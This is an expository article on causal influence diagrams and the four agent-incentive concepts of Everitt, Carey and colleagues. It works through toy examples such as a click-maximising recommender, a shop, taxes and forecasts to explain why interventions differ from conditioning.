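# Why Agent Incentive Concepts Need Interventions and Not Only Probabilities

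## What does an influence diagram say about a decision problem?

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the decision-maker's choices, uncertainties and payoffs, and its arrows show how these depend on one another. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and describe it as a replacement for the awkward decision trees analysts had drawn before. A tree for ten yes-or-no variables needs about a thousand branches, while an influence diagram needs ten nodes.

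Analysts traditionally drew these diagrams to help people decide well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to work out which variables a machine-learning system that performs optimally in a given situation would have reason to observe, respond to or control, and calls these reasons incentives. But an ordinary influence diagram fixes only probabilities, while several of the incentive concepts concern what would happen if somebody changed a variable that the agent does not choose.

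### Nodes, arrows and numbers

Suppose a recommender system shows a user either a calm post (D = 0) or a provocative one (D = 1). The user then becomes agitated (X = 1) or does not (X = 0), and clicks U times. This example is simplified from one by Everitt and colleagues, in which political or apolitical posts shift a user's opinion, and the posts and opinion together determine the clicks.

The post D is a decision node, agitation X is a chance node, and clicks U, which the recommender tries to maximize, are a utility node. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), Heckerman and Shachter draw these three kinds of node as a square, an oval and a diamond. Arrows run from D to X, from D to U and from X to U, and following the arrows from a node can never lead back to it. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it.

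Each node except the decision has a table of probabilities given its parents. Suppose a calm post agitates 20% of users and a provocative post agitates 80%. After a calm post, an unagitated user clicks twice and an agitated user clicks three times. After a provocative post, an unagitated user clicks once and an agitated user clicks four times. The decision has no table because the agent chooses those probabilities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still follows this convention, defining the diagrams with distributions for the non-decision variables only.

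By contrast, an arrow *into* a decision means that the agent knows the variable at the arrow's tail when it decides. Let T be the user's temper, which takes three values: touchy users (20%) become agitated whatever they see, excitable users (60%) only when a post provokes them, and placid users (20%) never. These shares reproduce the 20% and 80% above. Temper affects agitation, so an arrow runs from T to X. If the recommender also has a record of the user's temper, there is an arrow from T to D. Without that record, there is no such arrow, which means that the recommender cannot take temper into account.

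### What a policy adds

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's decision, possibly at random, for each observation it might make. For a recommender without the temper record, a policy is a number p, the probability of showing a provocative post. With the record, it is three such probabilities, one for each temper.

Once somebody fixes a policy π, every node has a table, and multiplying the tables gives a probability for each complete course of events:

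$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(d,x,u) = \pi(d)\,\Pr(x\mid d)\,\Pr(u\mid d,x)$$

This is the joint distribution under the policy. For the recommender without the record it comes to four possibilities.

| Post | User | Probability | Clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| calm | not agitated | 0.8 × (1 − p) | 2 |
| calm | agitated | 0.2 × (1 − p) | 3 |
| provocative | not agitated | 0.2 × p | 1 |
| provocative | agitated | 0.8 × p | 4 |

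Expected utility is the average number of clicks, with each row weighted by its probability. It is 2.2 if the recommender always shows calm posts, 3.4 if it always shows provocative ones, and 2.2 + 1.2p if it shows provocative posts with probability p. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility, so here it is p = 1. With the temper record, the recommender can raise expected utility to 3.6 by showing calm posts to placid users and provocative posts to everyone else.

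### The probabilistic reading

The simplest way to read an influence diagram is as a list of joint distributions, one for each policy the agent might adopt. Under this probabilistic reading, two diagrams with the same variables, decision and observations are equivalent exactly when they give the same joint distribution under every policy, even if their arrows differ.

In the three-node example, a policy only mixes the case of a calm post with the case of a provocative one, so two diagrams match under every policy if they agree on how agitation and clicks are distributed in each case. More generally, Heckerman and Shachter state in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995) that an influence diagram uniquely determines the joint distribution of the uncertain variables given the decisions. Everitt and colleagues use this notion of equivalence when they present diagrams that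 match under every policy but differ in their incentives.

On this reading, a missing arrow implies that some variables are independent given others, and d-separation identifies which. A set of known variables d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. The set blocks a path if it contains the middle node of a chain (A → W → B) or a fork (A ← W → B) on that path. A collider, where two arrows meet head to head (A → W ← B), blocks the path unless the set contains W or something downstream of W. Two d-separated nodes are independent given the set, whatever the numbers in the probability tables.

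Suppose the recommender has no temper record and picks posts by tossing a fair coin. The paths between temper and post are T → X ← D and T → X → U ← D. Each contains a collider, so the two are independent when nothing is known. Learning that the user is agitated opens the path T → X ← D, and temper and post become informative about each other: if an agitated user is not touchy, the post must have been provocative. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) note in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* that if no set of variables blocks every path between two others, those two are dependent under at least one choice of probability tables, though not necessarily under all.

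The diagram's only causal content concerns the decision. When the recommender changes its policy, only the factor π(d) in the product changes, while the tables for agitation and clicks stay the same. This is equivalent to an intervention that sets D. Setting D differs from conditioning on it when the recommender uses the temper record. Under the policy that spares placid users, those who receive a provocative post click four times on average. A recommender that took this as the effect of provocative posts and sent them to everybody would get an average of only 3.4 clicks. The diagram gives both numbers because it covers both policies.

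Hammond and colleagues place influence diagrams between purely statistical models and causal ones, since the diagrams treat decisions as interventions but the paths among the other variables need not be causal. Druzdzel and Simon (1993), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, make the same exception in a footnote: arrows into and out of decision nodes can be interpreted causally, but other arrows require additional assumptions. None of the listed distributions describes a case where someone other than the recommender decides whether the user is agitated.

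### Seeing, setting, and what would have happened

The notation for that missing operation is do(X = x). It means setting X to the value x from outside while every other mechanism stays as it was, where a mechanism is the rule that produces a variable from its parents. In the product above, do(X = 0) strikes out the factor Pr(x | d) and puts certainty of X = 0 in its place. A gentler version, the soft intervention, replaces the rule for X with another rule that has the same inputs. A calming notice that appears beside provocative posts would be one, since agitation would still depend on the post and the user, only differently. (Hammond and colleagues also let the new rule have new inputs; Everitt and colleagues do not.)

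The expression do(X = x) has a definite meaning only if there is some definite way of setting X, as one reply in the discussion below Hammond, Everitt and colleagues' introduction to causal models explains. This requirement is not trivial for agitation, because a notice and a walk round the block may both leave a user calm but affect clicks differently.

This operation lets us distinguish three questions about agitation. We again use the coin-tossing recommender and assume that the arrows do show what causes what.

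- *What should one expect on seeing that a user is not agitated?* Such users are four times as likely to have seen a calm post as a provocative one. The expected number of clicks is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.
- *What should one expect on setting the user to be unagitated?* The intervention reveals nothing about the post, which is still calm or provocative with equal probability. The answer is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.
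- *What would have happened in this very case?* A particular user saw a provocative post, became agitated and clicked four times. Had that user not become agitated, the post would still have been provocative, and there would have been one click.

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call the three activities seeing, doing and imagining. In their car example, asking whether braking hard now will avoid an accident is a question about doing, while asking whether hard braking prevented the accident is a question about imagining, because it starts from what actually happened. The questions form a hierarchy, usually named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Hammond and colleagues stress that each higher level requires stricter assumptions.

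### Functions, noise and potential responses

Probability tables are enough for questions about seeing, and tables with a causal reading are enough for questions about setting, but they generally can't answer questions about a particular case. Suppose a provocative post agitated a user, and we ask whether a calm post would have agitated the same user. With the three tempers above, 80% of users become agitated by a provocative post, and a quarter of those are touchy, so the answer is yes with probability 25%. Now suppose instead that 80% of users become agitated only by provocative posts, and the other 20%, who find calm posts maddening, only by calm ones. The tables are the same, with 20% agitated by a calm post and 80% by a provocative one, but now a calm post would never have agitated the same user. An experiment that assigned posts at random would not distinguish the two populations, because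 each user reacts to one post and nobody observes how that user would have reacted to the other.

The two populations differ in the function that maps a post and a user to a reaction. A structural causal influence model supplies such functions. It is an influence diagram in which each non-decision variable is a function of its parents and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to a 2002 proposal by A. P. Dawid. If the diagram leaves temper out, temper becomes the noise term for agitation, so X = 1 if the user is touchy, or if the user is excitable and the post is provocative. The function for clicks is the list of four click counts, with no noise needed. The decision has no function until a policy provides one, and a random policy has its own noise term, which here is the coin.

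The assumption that the noise terms are independent can fail. Suppose some users are bored at work, and boredom makes them both easier to agitate and quicker to click. Boredom is then a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that influences two recorded ones, and the noise terms for X and U are no longer independent. The framework handles this by adding boredom to the diagram as a node. Temper also needs a node if the recommender has access to it.

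Once the functions are specified, we can define a potential response, which is the value a variable would take under a stated intervention with the same noise terms. Let $X_0$ be the user's reaction under do(D = 0) and $X_1$ the reaction under do(D = 1). An excitable user has $X_0 = 0$ and $X_1 = 1$, whichever post the recommender actually shows. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues answer questions about a particular case by updating the probabilities of the noise terms on what happened, making the intervention, and then working out the consequences with the updated noise. For the agitated user, this means ruling out the placid temper, setting the post to calm, and finding that only the touchy quarter would still be agitated.

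Potential responses can also nest. Suppose the recommender shows a provocative post, but the user's agitation is whatever it would have been after a calm one. The resulting number of clicks is $U_{X_0}$. A touchy user would still be agitated and click four times, while everyone else would stay calm and click once, so the average is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The ordinary average for provocative posts is 3.4. The gap of 1.8 clicks is the part of the post's effect that runs through agitation, with the post itself held fixed. No policy can produce this combination, because the recommender can choose the post but cannot separately set the user's agitation.

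### The causal reading as an added assumption

The arrows in an influence diagram need not show causes, although everything since the introduction of do(X = x) has assumed that they do. Heckerman and Shachter distinguish information arrows, which point into decisions, from relevance arrows, which represent probabilistic dependence among the other nodes. According to a handbook appendix titled *Influence Diagrams*, Howard came to prefer the word "relevance" to "influence" because an arrow between two uncertain events means only that knowledge of one bears on the other. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995), Heckerman and Shachter call an ordinary influence diagram an inadequate representation of causal dependence. Everitt and colleagues agree, but add that one can still infer some causal structure from such a diagram. They make the causal reading an explicit assumption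 by adding "causal" to the name and stipulating that the edges reflect the causal structure of the environment.

Assuming that an influence diagram is causal adds information that its probabilities do not contain. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a sprinkler and a lawn. The joint distribution of whether the sprinkler is on and whether the grass is green can be written as P(sprinkler) × P(grass | sprinkler) or as P(grass) × P(sprinkler | grass). Turning the sprinkler on means replacing the sprinkler's factor, but without the causal graph we cannot tell which product to replace it in. Replacing it in the first product changes the probability that the grass is green, while replacing it in the second does not.

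The arrow from agitation to clicks can therefore mean two things. On the probabilistic reading, it means that agitation helps to predict clicks among users who saw the same post. On the causal reading, with the same tables and the same coin, it also implies that moderators who could set users' moods themselves would see an average of 1.5 clicks per user if they kept everyone calm and 3.5 if they agitated everyone.

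## What do the four incentive concepts measure?

The framework of Everitt and colleagues has four incentive concepts. Value of information, the oldest, and value of control come from decision analysis and measure how much better an agent could do if it knew more or controlled more. For example, a record of users' tempers lets the recommender raise its average from 3.4 clicks to 3.6, so temper's value of information is 0.2 clicks. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives date from 2020 and concern the information and influence an agent already has.

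### Two small models

Two models with very few numbers are enough to compute all four. Every variable except utility is either 0 or 1.

In Model 1, a shop decides whether to send a customer a reminder (D = 1) or not (D = 0). The customer comes back (X = 1) exactly when reminded, so X = D. A returning customer is worth 2 and a reminder costs 1:

$$U = 2X - D$$

The arrows are D → X, D → U and X → U. Sending the reminder gives U = 1 and not sending it gives U = 0, so the only optimal policy is D = 1.

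In Model 2, a user is interested in sport (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), with equal probability. A profile label X copies the interest, so X = Y. A recommender sees the label and shows either a sports item (D = 1) or something else (D = 0). Sports fans are worth 1 more than other users, and the recommender earns another 1 if the item matches the label:

$$U = X + \mathbb{1}(D = X)$$

The arrows are Y → X, X → D, X → U and D → U. The only optimal policy is to match the label, which earns 2 from fans and 1 from everyone else, or 1.5 on average.

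### Value of information

To find the value of information of a variable X, we compare the best the agent can do when it sees X before deciding with the best it can do when it does not. Write $\mathcal V^*(\mathcal M)$ for the highest expected utility that any policy achieves in a model $\mathcal M$. Then

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = \mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_{X\to D}) - \mathcal V^*(\mathcal M_{X\not\to D})$$

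where $\mathcal M_{X\to D}$ has an arrow from X to the decision and $\mathcal M_{X\not\to D}$ does not. One of these is the model as it stands, depending on whether the agent already observes X. The variable has value of information if the difference is positive.

In Model 2, a recommender without the label would still average 0.5 from the fans, but its item would match only half the time, for a total of 1. The label is therefore worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Observing the interest Y as well would add nothing, because it can be inferred from the label. This measure does not apply to X in Model 1, because the customer's return is a consequence of the decision and an arrow from X to D would create a cycle.

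Adding or removing the arrow changes only what the agent knows. The model's other rules stay the same because the arrow leads into the decision node, the only node that has no rule until a policy supplies one. Everitt and colleagues credit the concept to Howard's 1966 article *Information Value Theory*, published about a decade before influence diagrams were introduced.

The graph alone can show that an observation has no value to the agent. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the simple case O → D → U. The only path from the observation O to the utility U runs through the decision D, so O gives no further information about U once D is known, and the agent can choose just as well without it. More generally, an observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. Otherwise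 it is requisite. For a variable that the agent does not observe, we add an arrow from it to the decision and then apply the same test.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applies the test to a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The system sees a step count and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The step count is requisite because it is evidence of physical activity, which affects the best calorie intake. The distance estimate is not requisite because it adds no information to the step count. Physical activity also passes the test, even though the system cannot measure it.

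### What a model has and what a graph admits

A nonrequisite variable has no value of information in any model with that graph. A requisite variable may or may not have it, depending on the model. A model *has* value of information for X if the difference above is positive, and a graph *admits* it if at least one model with that graph has it. We use both verbs the same way for the other three concepts.

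For example, if Model 2 keeps its graph but its utility becomes U = X + D, the best decision is D = 1 whatever the label. The average utility is 1.5 with or without the label, so the label has no value of information in this model, although the graph still admits it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits value of information for a variable exactly when the variable is requisite. Soundness, which was already known, means that if a variable is not requisite, no model with that graph has value of information for it. Completeness means that if a variable is requisite, some model with that graph has value of information for it. Everitt and colleagues fault a 1999 proof by Nielsen and Jensen for showing only that utility depends on the variable. Dependence is not enough, because in the modified Model 2 utility depends on the label, but seeing the label does not raise the highest attainable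 expected utility. Everitt and colleagues instead construct a model in which the observation raises expected utility.

### The minimal reduction

The minimal reduction of a graph is what remains after deleting every arrow from a nonrequisite observation into the decision. In a plain-language introduction to incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who sees the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived, then decides whether to water his lawn. The newspaper is nonrequisite, so the minimal reduction drops the arrow from newspaper to sprinkler and keeps the one from forecast to sprinkler.

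Deleting the arrow does not make Mr Jones worse off. If he has an optimal policy that treats mornings with and without a newspaper differently, he could instead act every morning as that policy prescribes for mornings with one. Given the forecast and the watering, the grass does not depend on the newspaper, so the new policy does just as well. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that every model with a single decision has an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations.

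The reduction also matters for control. The full graph has a directed path from newspaper to sprinkler to grass, which wrongly suggests that Mr Jones could make his lawn greener by rearranging his newspaper deliveries. The minimal reduction does not have this path.

### Value of control

Value of control is the gain from letting the agent choose the rule that produces X, along with its own policy:

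$$\mathrm{VoC}(X) = \max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb E_\pi[\,\mathcal U_{g^X}] - \max_{\pi}\mathbb E_\pi[\,\mathcal U\,]$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is total utility, and $\mathcal U_{g^X}$ is total utility under a soft intervention $g^X$ that takes X's parents and X's noise term as inputs.

In Model 1 the only parent of X is D, so the shop could make X always 0, always 1, a copy of D or the reverse of D. Its best choice is to make the customer come back regardless and send no reminder, which gives a utility of 2. Without control it gets 1, so the value of control is 1. In Model 2 the interest Y has no parents, and the best rule makes every user a sports fan. The label is then always 1, the recommender matches it, and utility is 2. The value of control of Y is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

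In both models a constant rule, which amounts to an ordinary do(X = x), is enough, but this is not always the case. Suppose Y is a fair coin, a report X agrees with it 75% of the time, and an agent that sees only the report earns 1 if D = Y. The agent averages 0.75 by trusting the report. Fixing the report at either value would remove its information and lower the average to 0.5, while replacing the rule with X = Y would make the report perfect and raise the average to 1. The report therefore has a value of control of 0.25, all of it from better information. Mr Jones might likewise want to control the weather forecast to make it more accurate. A soft intervention can improve the report only because Y was already one of its parents.

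A graph admits value of control for X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. The path can have length zero, so every utility node meets this condition. The proof that this path is necessary relies on soft interventions keeping X's inputs the same. The changed model therefore has the same graph and the same minimal reduction, so some optimal policy still ignores the nonrequisite observations. If X can reach utility only through those observations, the agent gains nothing by choosing X's rule.

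Everitt and colleagues trace value of control to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which already contained a weaker test, under which a variable has no value of control if it has no directed path to utility. Matheson's 1990 chapter *Using Influence Diagrams to Value Information and Control* covers both concepts.

### Valuing what one cannot influence

In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of information an "observation incentive" and a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argues that these labels overstate what drives an agent. For example, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could do nothing to bring that about. A pilot would gain from knowing the altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair.

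The interest Y in Model 2 is an example of this. Controlling Y would be worth 0.5 to the recommender, but nothing the recommender shows can change it. To predict what an optimal agent will do, we need to know which variables its decision can respond to and which it can affect. Carey and colleagues therefore proposed a response incentive and a "control incentive", which the 2021 paper renamed the instrumental control incentive.

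### Response incentives

A variable X has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some intervention on X would change the decision. That is, for every $\pi^*$ there are a value x and a setting ε of the noise terms for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

The right-hand side is the decision the policy actually makes under that noise, and the left-hand side is the decision it would make under the same noise after do(X = x).

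In Model 2, a user with no interest in sport has label 0, and the recommender shows something other than sport. Under do(Y = 1), the label becomes 1 and the recommender shows sport. Since matching the label is the only optimal policy, both Y and the label have a response incentive.

Everitt and colleagues call these post-policy interventions, meaning that the agent cannot revise its policy in response. This matters in Model 2 because a recommender that knew in advance that every user would be a sports fan could show sport every time without consulting the label.

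A graph admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. In Model 2 the path is Y → X → D. In Model 1 nothing leads into the decision, so no variable has a response incentive. Mr Jones's watering responds to the forecast and, through it, to the weather. The definition requires *every* optimal policy to respond, which excludes the newspaper. He might have an optimal policy that responds to it, for instance if he breaks ties that way, but he has another that does not.

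A variable can have a response incentive without value of information, or value of information without a response incentive. The interest Y has a response incentive but no value of information, because the label already reveals it. If we hide the label, the recommender's best average drops to 1 and Y gains a value of information of 0.5. Y also loses its response incentive, since nothing connects it to the decision. Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades, where race affects which high school an applicant attended and the school affects the grade. If the predictor has the school as an input, the graph admits a response incentive on race but no value of information. Without that input, the graph admits value of information for race but no response incentive.

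(Older papers on influence diagrams also use the word "responsiveness", but for whether the decision affects X, which is the opposite direction.)

### Instrumental control incentives

The instrumental control incentive concerns the part of the decision's effect on utility that runs through X. It uses the nested potential response from the clicks example. The agent follows an optimal policy $\pi^*$, but X takes the value $X_d$ that it would have had if the decision had been d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in a given decision context, meaning a given set of observed values $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if for every optimal policy

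$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal U_{X_d} - \mathcal U \;\big|\; \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0$$

The 2021 definition does not specify which d this refers to. Carey and colleagues' version requires only that some alternative decision makes the average difference nonzero.

In Model 1, the optimal policy is to send the reminder, so D = 1 and utility is 1. Had the shop not sent it, the customer would not have come back, so $X_0 = 0$. Keeping D = 1 but setting X to $X_0$ gives U = 2 × 0 − 1 = −1. Since this differs from the original utility of 1, X has an instrumental control incentive.

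We can also picture the agent's decision as two copies, one that acts only through X and one that acts through every other path. In Model 1, utility becomes 2d − D, where d is the copy that acts through X and D is the other copy. Changing d changes utility, so the incentive is present. The earlier recommender has the same kind of incentive on agitation, because its provocative posts would average 1.6 clicks rather than 3.4 if users reacted to them as they do to calm posts.

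An instrumental control incentive requires the decision's influence on X to change utility, but not to raise it. Suppose X is now the customer's annoyance at a reminder, still with X = D, and utility is U = 2D − X. Sending the reminder is still optimal and gives utility 1. If the shop sent the reminder but annoyance stayed at its no-reminder level, utility would be 2, so there is an instrumental control incentive on annoyance. The shop would prefer less annoyance but cannot reduce it without giving up the reminder.

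Instrumental control incentives exclude effects that make no difference to utility. If reminders also fill the customer's inbox and the shop does not care, there is no instrumental control incentive on the inbox, even though every optimal policy fills it. Carey covers these side effects with a separate concept, the impact incentive, which applies whether or not the influence serves the agent's goal.

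A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. In Model 2 no path leads from D to Y, so $Y_d$ always equals Y and the difference in the formula is zero. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on Y, even though the value of control is 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues describe the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control. This is accurate for graphs, since any graph that admits the incentive on X also admits value of control for X, but it does not hold for individual models. If X = D and U = X, the agent picks D = 1 and gets the maximum utility of 1, so control of X would add no utility. X still has an instrumental control incentive, because the nested utility with d = 0 is 0 rather than 1.

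### What each definition changes

The table sets out what each definition alters, and whether the agent gets to choose a new policy afterwards.

| Concept | What changes | Policy | X in Model 1 | Y in Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | whether the agent sees the variable | chosen again | undefined | 0 |
| Value of control | the rule that produces the variable | chosen again | 1 | 0.5 |
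| Response incentive | the variable's value, set from outside | fixed | no | yes |
| Instrumental control incentive | the variable's value, set to what another decision would have produced | fixed | yes | no |

Value of information is the only one of the four concepts that leaves every variable's rule unchanged. It compares the best policies with and without an observation, and an ordinary influence diagram gives the probabilities for both. Everitt and colleagues therefore note that their results on value of information do not require the diagram to be causal. The other three definitions replace the rule for X, sometimes with just a fixed value, so they depend on what would happen to the rest of the model if X were produced differently.

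## Why is learning a variable's value different from setting it?

Calculating the value of control requires an intervention, because conditioning can give the wrong answer. Suppose we took the joint distribution, conditioned on the value of X that goes with the highest utility, and counted the improvement as the gain from controlling X. In the clicks example, this estimate would have been close, since seeing an unagitated user gave 1.8 clicks and making a user unagitated gave 1.5. In other cases, the estimated gain and the actual gain can have opposite signs.

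In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) separate three quantities. The value of revelation is the gain from learning that X took its best value. The value of do is the gain from fixing X at its best value. The value of control is the gain from choosing how X depends on its parents. Ronald Howard suggested using revelation when fixing X is cumbersome or implausible. Revelation makes sense only for variables that the agent's own decision does not affect, because otherwise the agent would learn the result of a choice it had not yet made.

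### Income and tax

In Shachter and Heckerman's example, income affects tax, and disposable income is what remains after tax. Suppose that with probability 0.9 a person earns 50 and pays 10 in tax. With probability 0.1 the person has lost their job, has an income of 10 and pays no tax. Expected disposable income is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37.

If the person learns that they will pay no tax, they must have lost their job, so the expectation drops to 10. If somebody sets the tax to zero, the person's income is unaffected, and the expectation rises to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46.

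| Tax | Expected disposable income on learning it | Expected disposable income on setting it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 46 |
| 10 | 40 | 36 |

The best tax to learn about is 10, which gives 40, and the best tax to set is 0, which gives 46. Leaving the tax alone gives 37, so the value of revelation is 40 − 37 = 3 and the value of do is 46 − 37 = 9. Someone who set the tax to 10 in every case because it was the best value to learn about would get 36, less than leaving it alone.

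Both columns average the same outcomes, but with different weights. Let y be the value of X's parents, and let v(x, y) be expected utility when X = x and the parents are y. If no later decision depends on seeing X, then

$$\text{learn } x:\ \sum_y P(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)\qquad \text{set } x:\ \sum_y P(y)\,v(x,y)\qquad \text{choose the rule}:\ \sum_y P(y)\max_x v(x,y)$$

Learning the value of x changes our beliefs about the causes of x, but setting x does not. Choosing a rule that picks x based on y is never worse than setting one value throughout, because the rule can pick a different x for each y.

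With these numbers the best rule also gives 46, because zero tax is best at either income. The values of control and do differ if a person with an income of 10 who pays 10 in tax receives a benefit worth 15. The best rule then taxes only the low income and gives 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 15 = 46.5. The values of revelation, do and control are now 3, 9 and 9.5.

Shachter and Heckerman point out that all three would agree if the person already knew their income, since the tax would then reveal nothing more about it. (Methods that adjust for common causes in data rely on the same fact.)

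They also remark that learning a variable's value is hard to treat as something one would pay for. In the original example, the person learns with probability 0.9 that the tax is 10 and gains 3, and learns with probability 0.1 that there is no tax and loses 27. The average is zero, which is the value of information about the tax to somebody with no decision to make.

Because of this averaging, the effect of learning X's value is a poor measure of the effect of setting it. If expected utility differs between the values of X, observing at least one of them must raise expected utility above its average, even when X has no influence on utility. Everitt and colleagues (2019) give the example of dirty gym clothes, which are evidence of physical activity and so of fitness. Dirtying the clothes without exercising does not improve fitness, but a measure based on conditioning would still assign the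 clothes a value of control.

### Conditioning on success

Some machine-learning methods choose actions by conditioning on a good outcome. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded behavior which action usually came next, given the situation and the total reward that followed. The user then specifies a high reward, and the system predicts the action that would go with it.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling problem where imitating the records with a high reward fails no matter how much data the system has. One action always pays 1. A second pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third never pays exactly 1. The records contain each action equally often, so of those with a reward of 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third show the gamble. A system that imitates those records gambles a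 third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, while always taking the safe action would pay 1.

The cause is the same as in the tax example. Conditioning on a reward of 1 selects the gambles that went well, but choosing to gamble does not make them go well. Paster and colleagues prove that such a system reliably achieves a target exactly when conditioning on the target leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. They fix the problem by grouping the records so that a record's group carries no information about luck, then conditioning on the group's average reward. This raised the score from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a randomized opponent, where the best possible score is 1, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) also separates what a policy controls from the randomness of the environment,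 and reports large gains where rewards are highly random.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) partly defends conditioning. It attributes the failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the quantity one cares about, and argues that when the two match, conditioning improves cautiously on the recorded behavior. The gambling problem is consistent with this. If success means a reward of exactly 1, imitating the successful records raises the success rate from 1/2 to 5/6, but average reward falls because the criterion ignores the size of the losses. The defense applies only to choosing among the agent's own actions, so it gives no reason to think that conditioning on some other variable shows what setting that variable would achieve.

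Philosophers face a related choice about how a rational agent should evaluate its acts. Causal decision theory judges acts by their effects. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2015) revisits a proposal by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour to understand this theory in terms of interventions.

### Forecasts and the option to do nothing

Fixing a variable can also destroy information, as it did with the earlier report that was right 75% of the time. In another of Shachter and Heckerman's examples, a firm sees a forecast of demand before choosing how much stock to hold. Suppose that demand is equally likely to be high or low, the forecast is right 80% of the time, and profit is 1 if the stock matches demand and 0 otherwise. Following the forecast gives an expected profit of 0.8. Fixing the forecast at "high" lowers this to 0.5, while making the forecast copy demand raises it to 1.

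The value of control is 0.2, the same amount the firm would gain from seeing demand itself. Fixing the forecast at its best value lowers expected profit by 0.3.

Learning that the forecast is "high" can also raise the firm's expected payoff even though setting it to "high" lowers that payoff. Suppose that matching high demand earns 2 and matching low demand still earns 1. Following the forecast now earns 1.2 on average. If the firm learns that the forecast is "high", it can expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, a gain of 0.4 over that average. If it fixes the forecast at "high", it does best by always stocking for high demand, which earns 1 on average, a loss of 0.2.

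Shachter and Heckerman describe the value of do for the forecast as zero. A firm that is free to leave the forecast alone will do so, and the power to fix it is then worth nothing. Read literally, however, their definition gives −0.3 in the simpler version of the example, because it compares the best fixed value with "idle", their term for the option in which nobody intervenes and X arises as it normally would. Value of control does not need to be corrected for the option of leaving X alone, because the rules the agent can choose from include the existing one.

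The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* has a similar case about a fire alarm. An agent decides whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help, and its best expected utility is −22.6. If the agent must set whether there is smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, its best expected utility falls to −23.2, because smoke no longer indicates fire. If it sees whether there is a fire before setting the smoke, the value rises to −2.0, because observing the fire lets it know when to call.

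Setting a variable can do harm even when nobody uses it as a signal. In *Structural Causal Bandits*, Lee and Bareinboim (2018) construct a model with a hidden fair coin U. U determines X through an intermediate variable, so that X is always the opposite of U. The reward is 1 when X and U differ and 0 otherwise. If X is left alone, the reward is always 1. If X is set to 0 or 1, it differs from U only half the time, so the average reward is 0.5.

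In simulations of a related model, a learning algorithm that always set both available variables never found the best option, which was to set one and leave the other alone, no matter how many trials it had. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore treat whether to intervene, and on what, as a learning task in its own right.

### When the three values agree

Learning, fixing and controlling X are all worth the same in two situations. Either X has no parents, or X d-separates its parents from utility, meaning that once we know X, its parents give no further information about utility.

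Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the separation condition with a disease, where exposure affects infection and infection affects health. Suppose half the population is exposed, 40% of those exposed become infected, and health is 1 without infection and 0 with it. Average health is then 0.8. Learning that a person is uninfected makes it less likely that they were exposed, but once we know whether they are infected, exposure doesn't change our estimate of their health. Learning, setting and the best rule all give health of 1, which is 0.2 above the average.

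The proof adds a node I for the intervention, with a single arrow into X. I is either idle or set to one of X's values. The best value is denoted x*, and utility is denoted U.

To compare learning with setting, note that after the intervention X is certain to equal x*, so conditioning on X = x* as well changes nothing:

$$P(u\mid I=x^*) = P(u\mid X=x^*, I=x^*)$$

Once X is known, I makes no difference to U. Every path from I to U begins with I → X. If the path leaves X along an outgoing arrow, knowing X blocks it. If it goes to a parent Y of X instead, then X is a collider, I → X ← Y, and knowing X opens that part of the path. But the rest of the path, from Y to U, is blocked because X separates Y from U by assumption. So we can replace I = x* with I = idle on the right-hand side, which gives the distribution after merely learning that X = x*.

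To compare control with do, let a rule g set X to g(y) when the parents are y. Since X separates the parents from utility,

$$P(u\mid g, y) = P(u\mid X=g(y))$$

The parents now matter only through the value the rule picks, so the same value is best for every y. The best rule is therefore constant, and a constant rule fixes X. If X has no parents, a rule has nothing to depend on and no path can go back through X, so all three values are equal.

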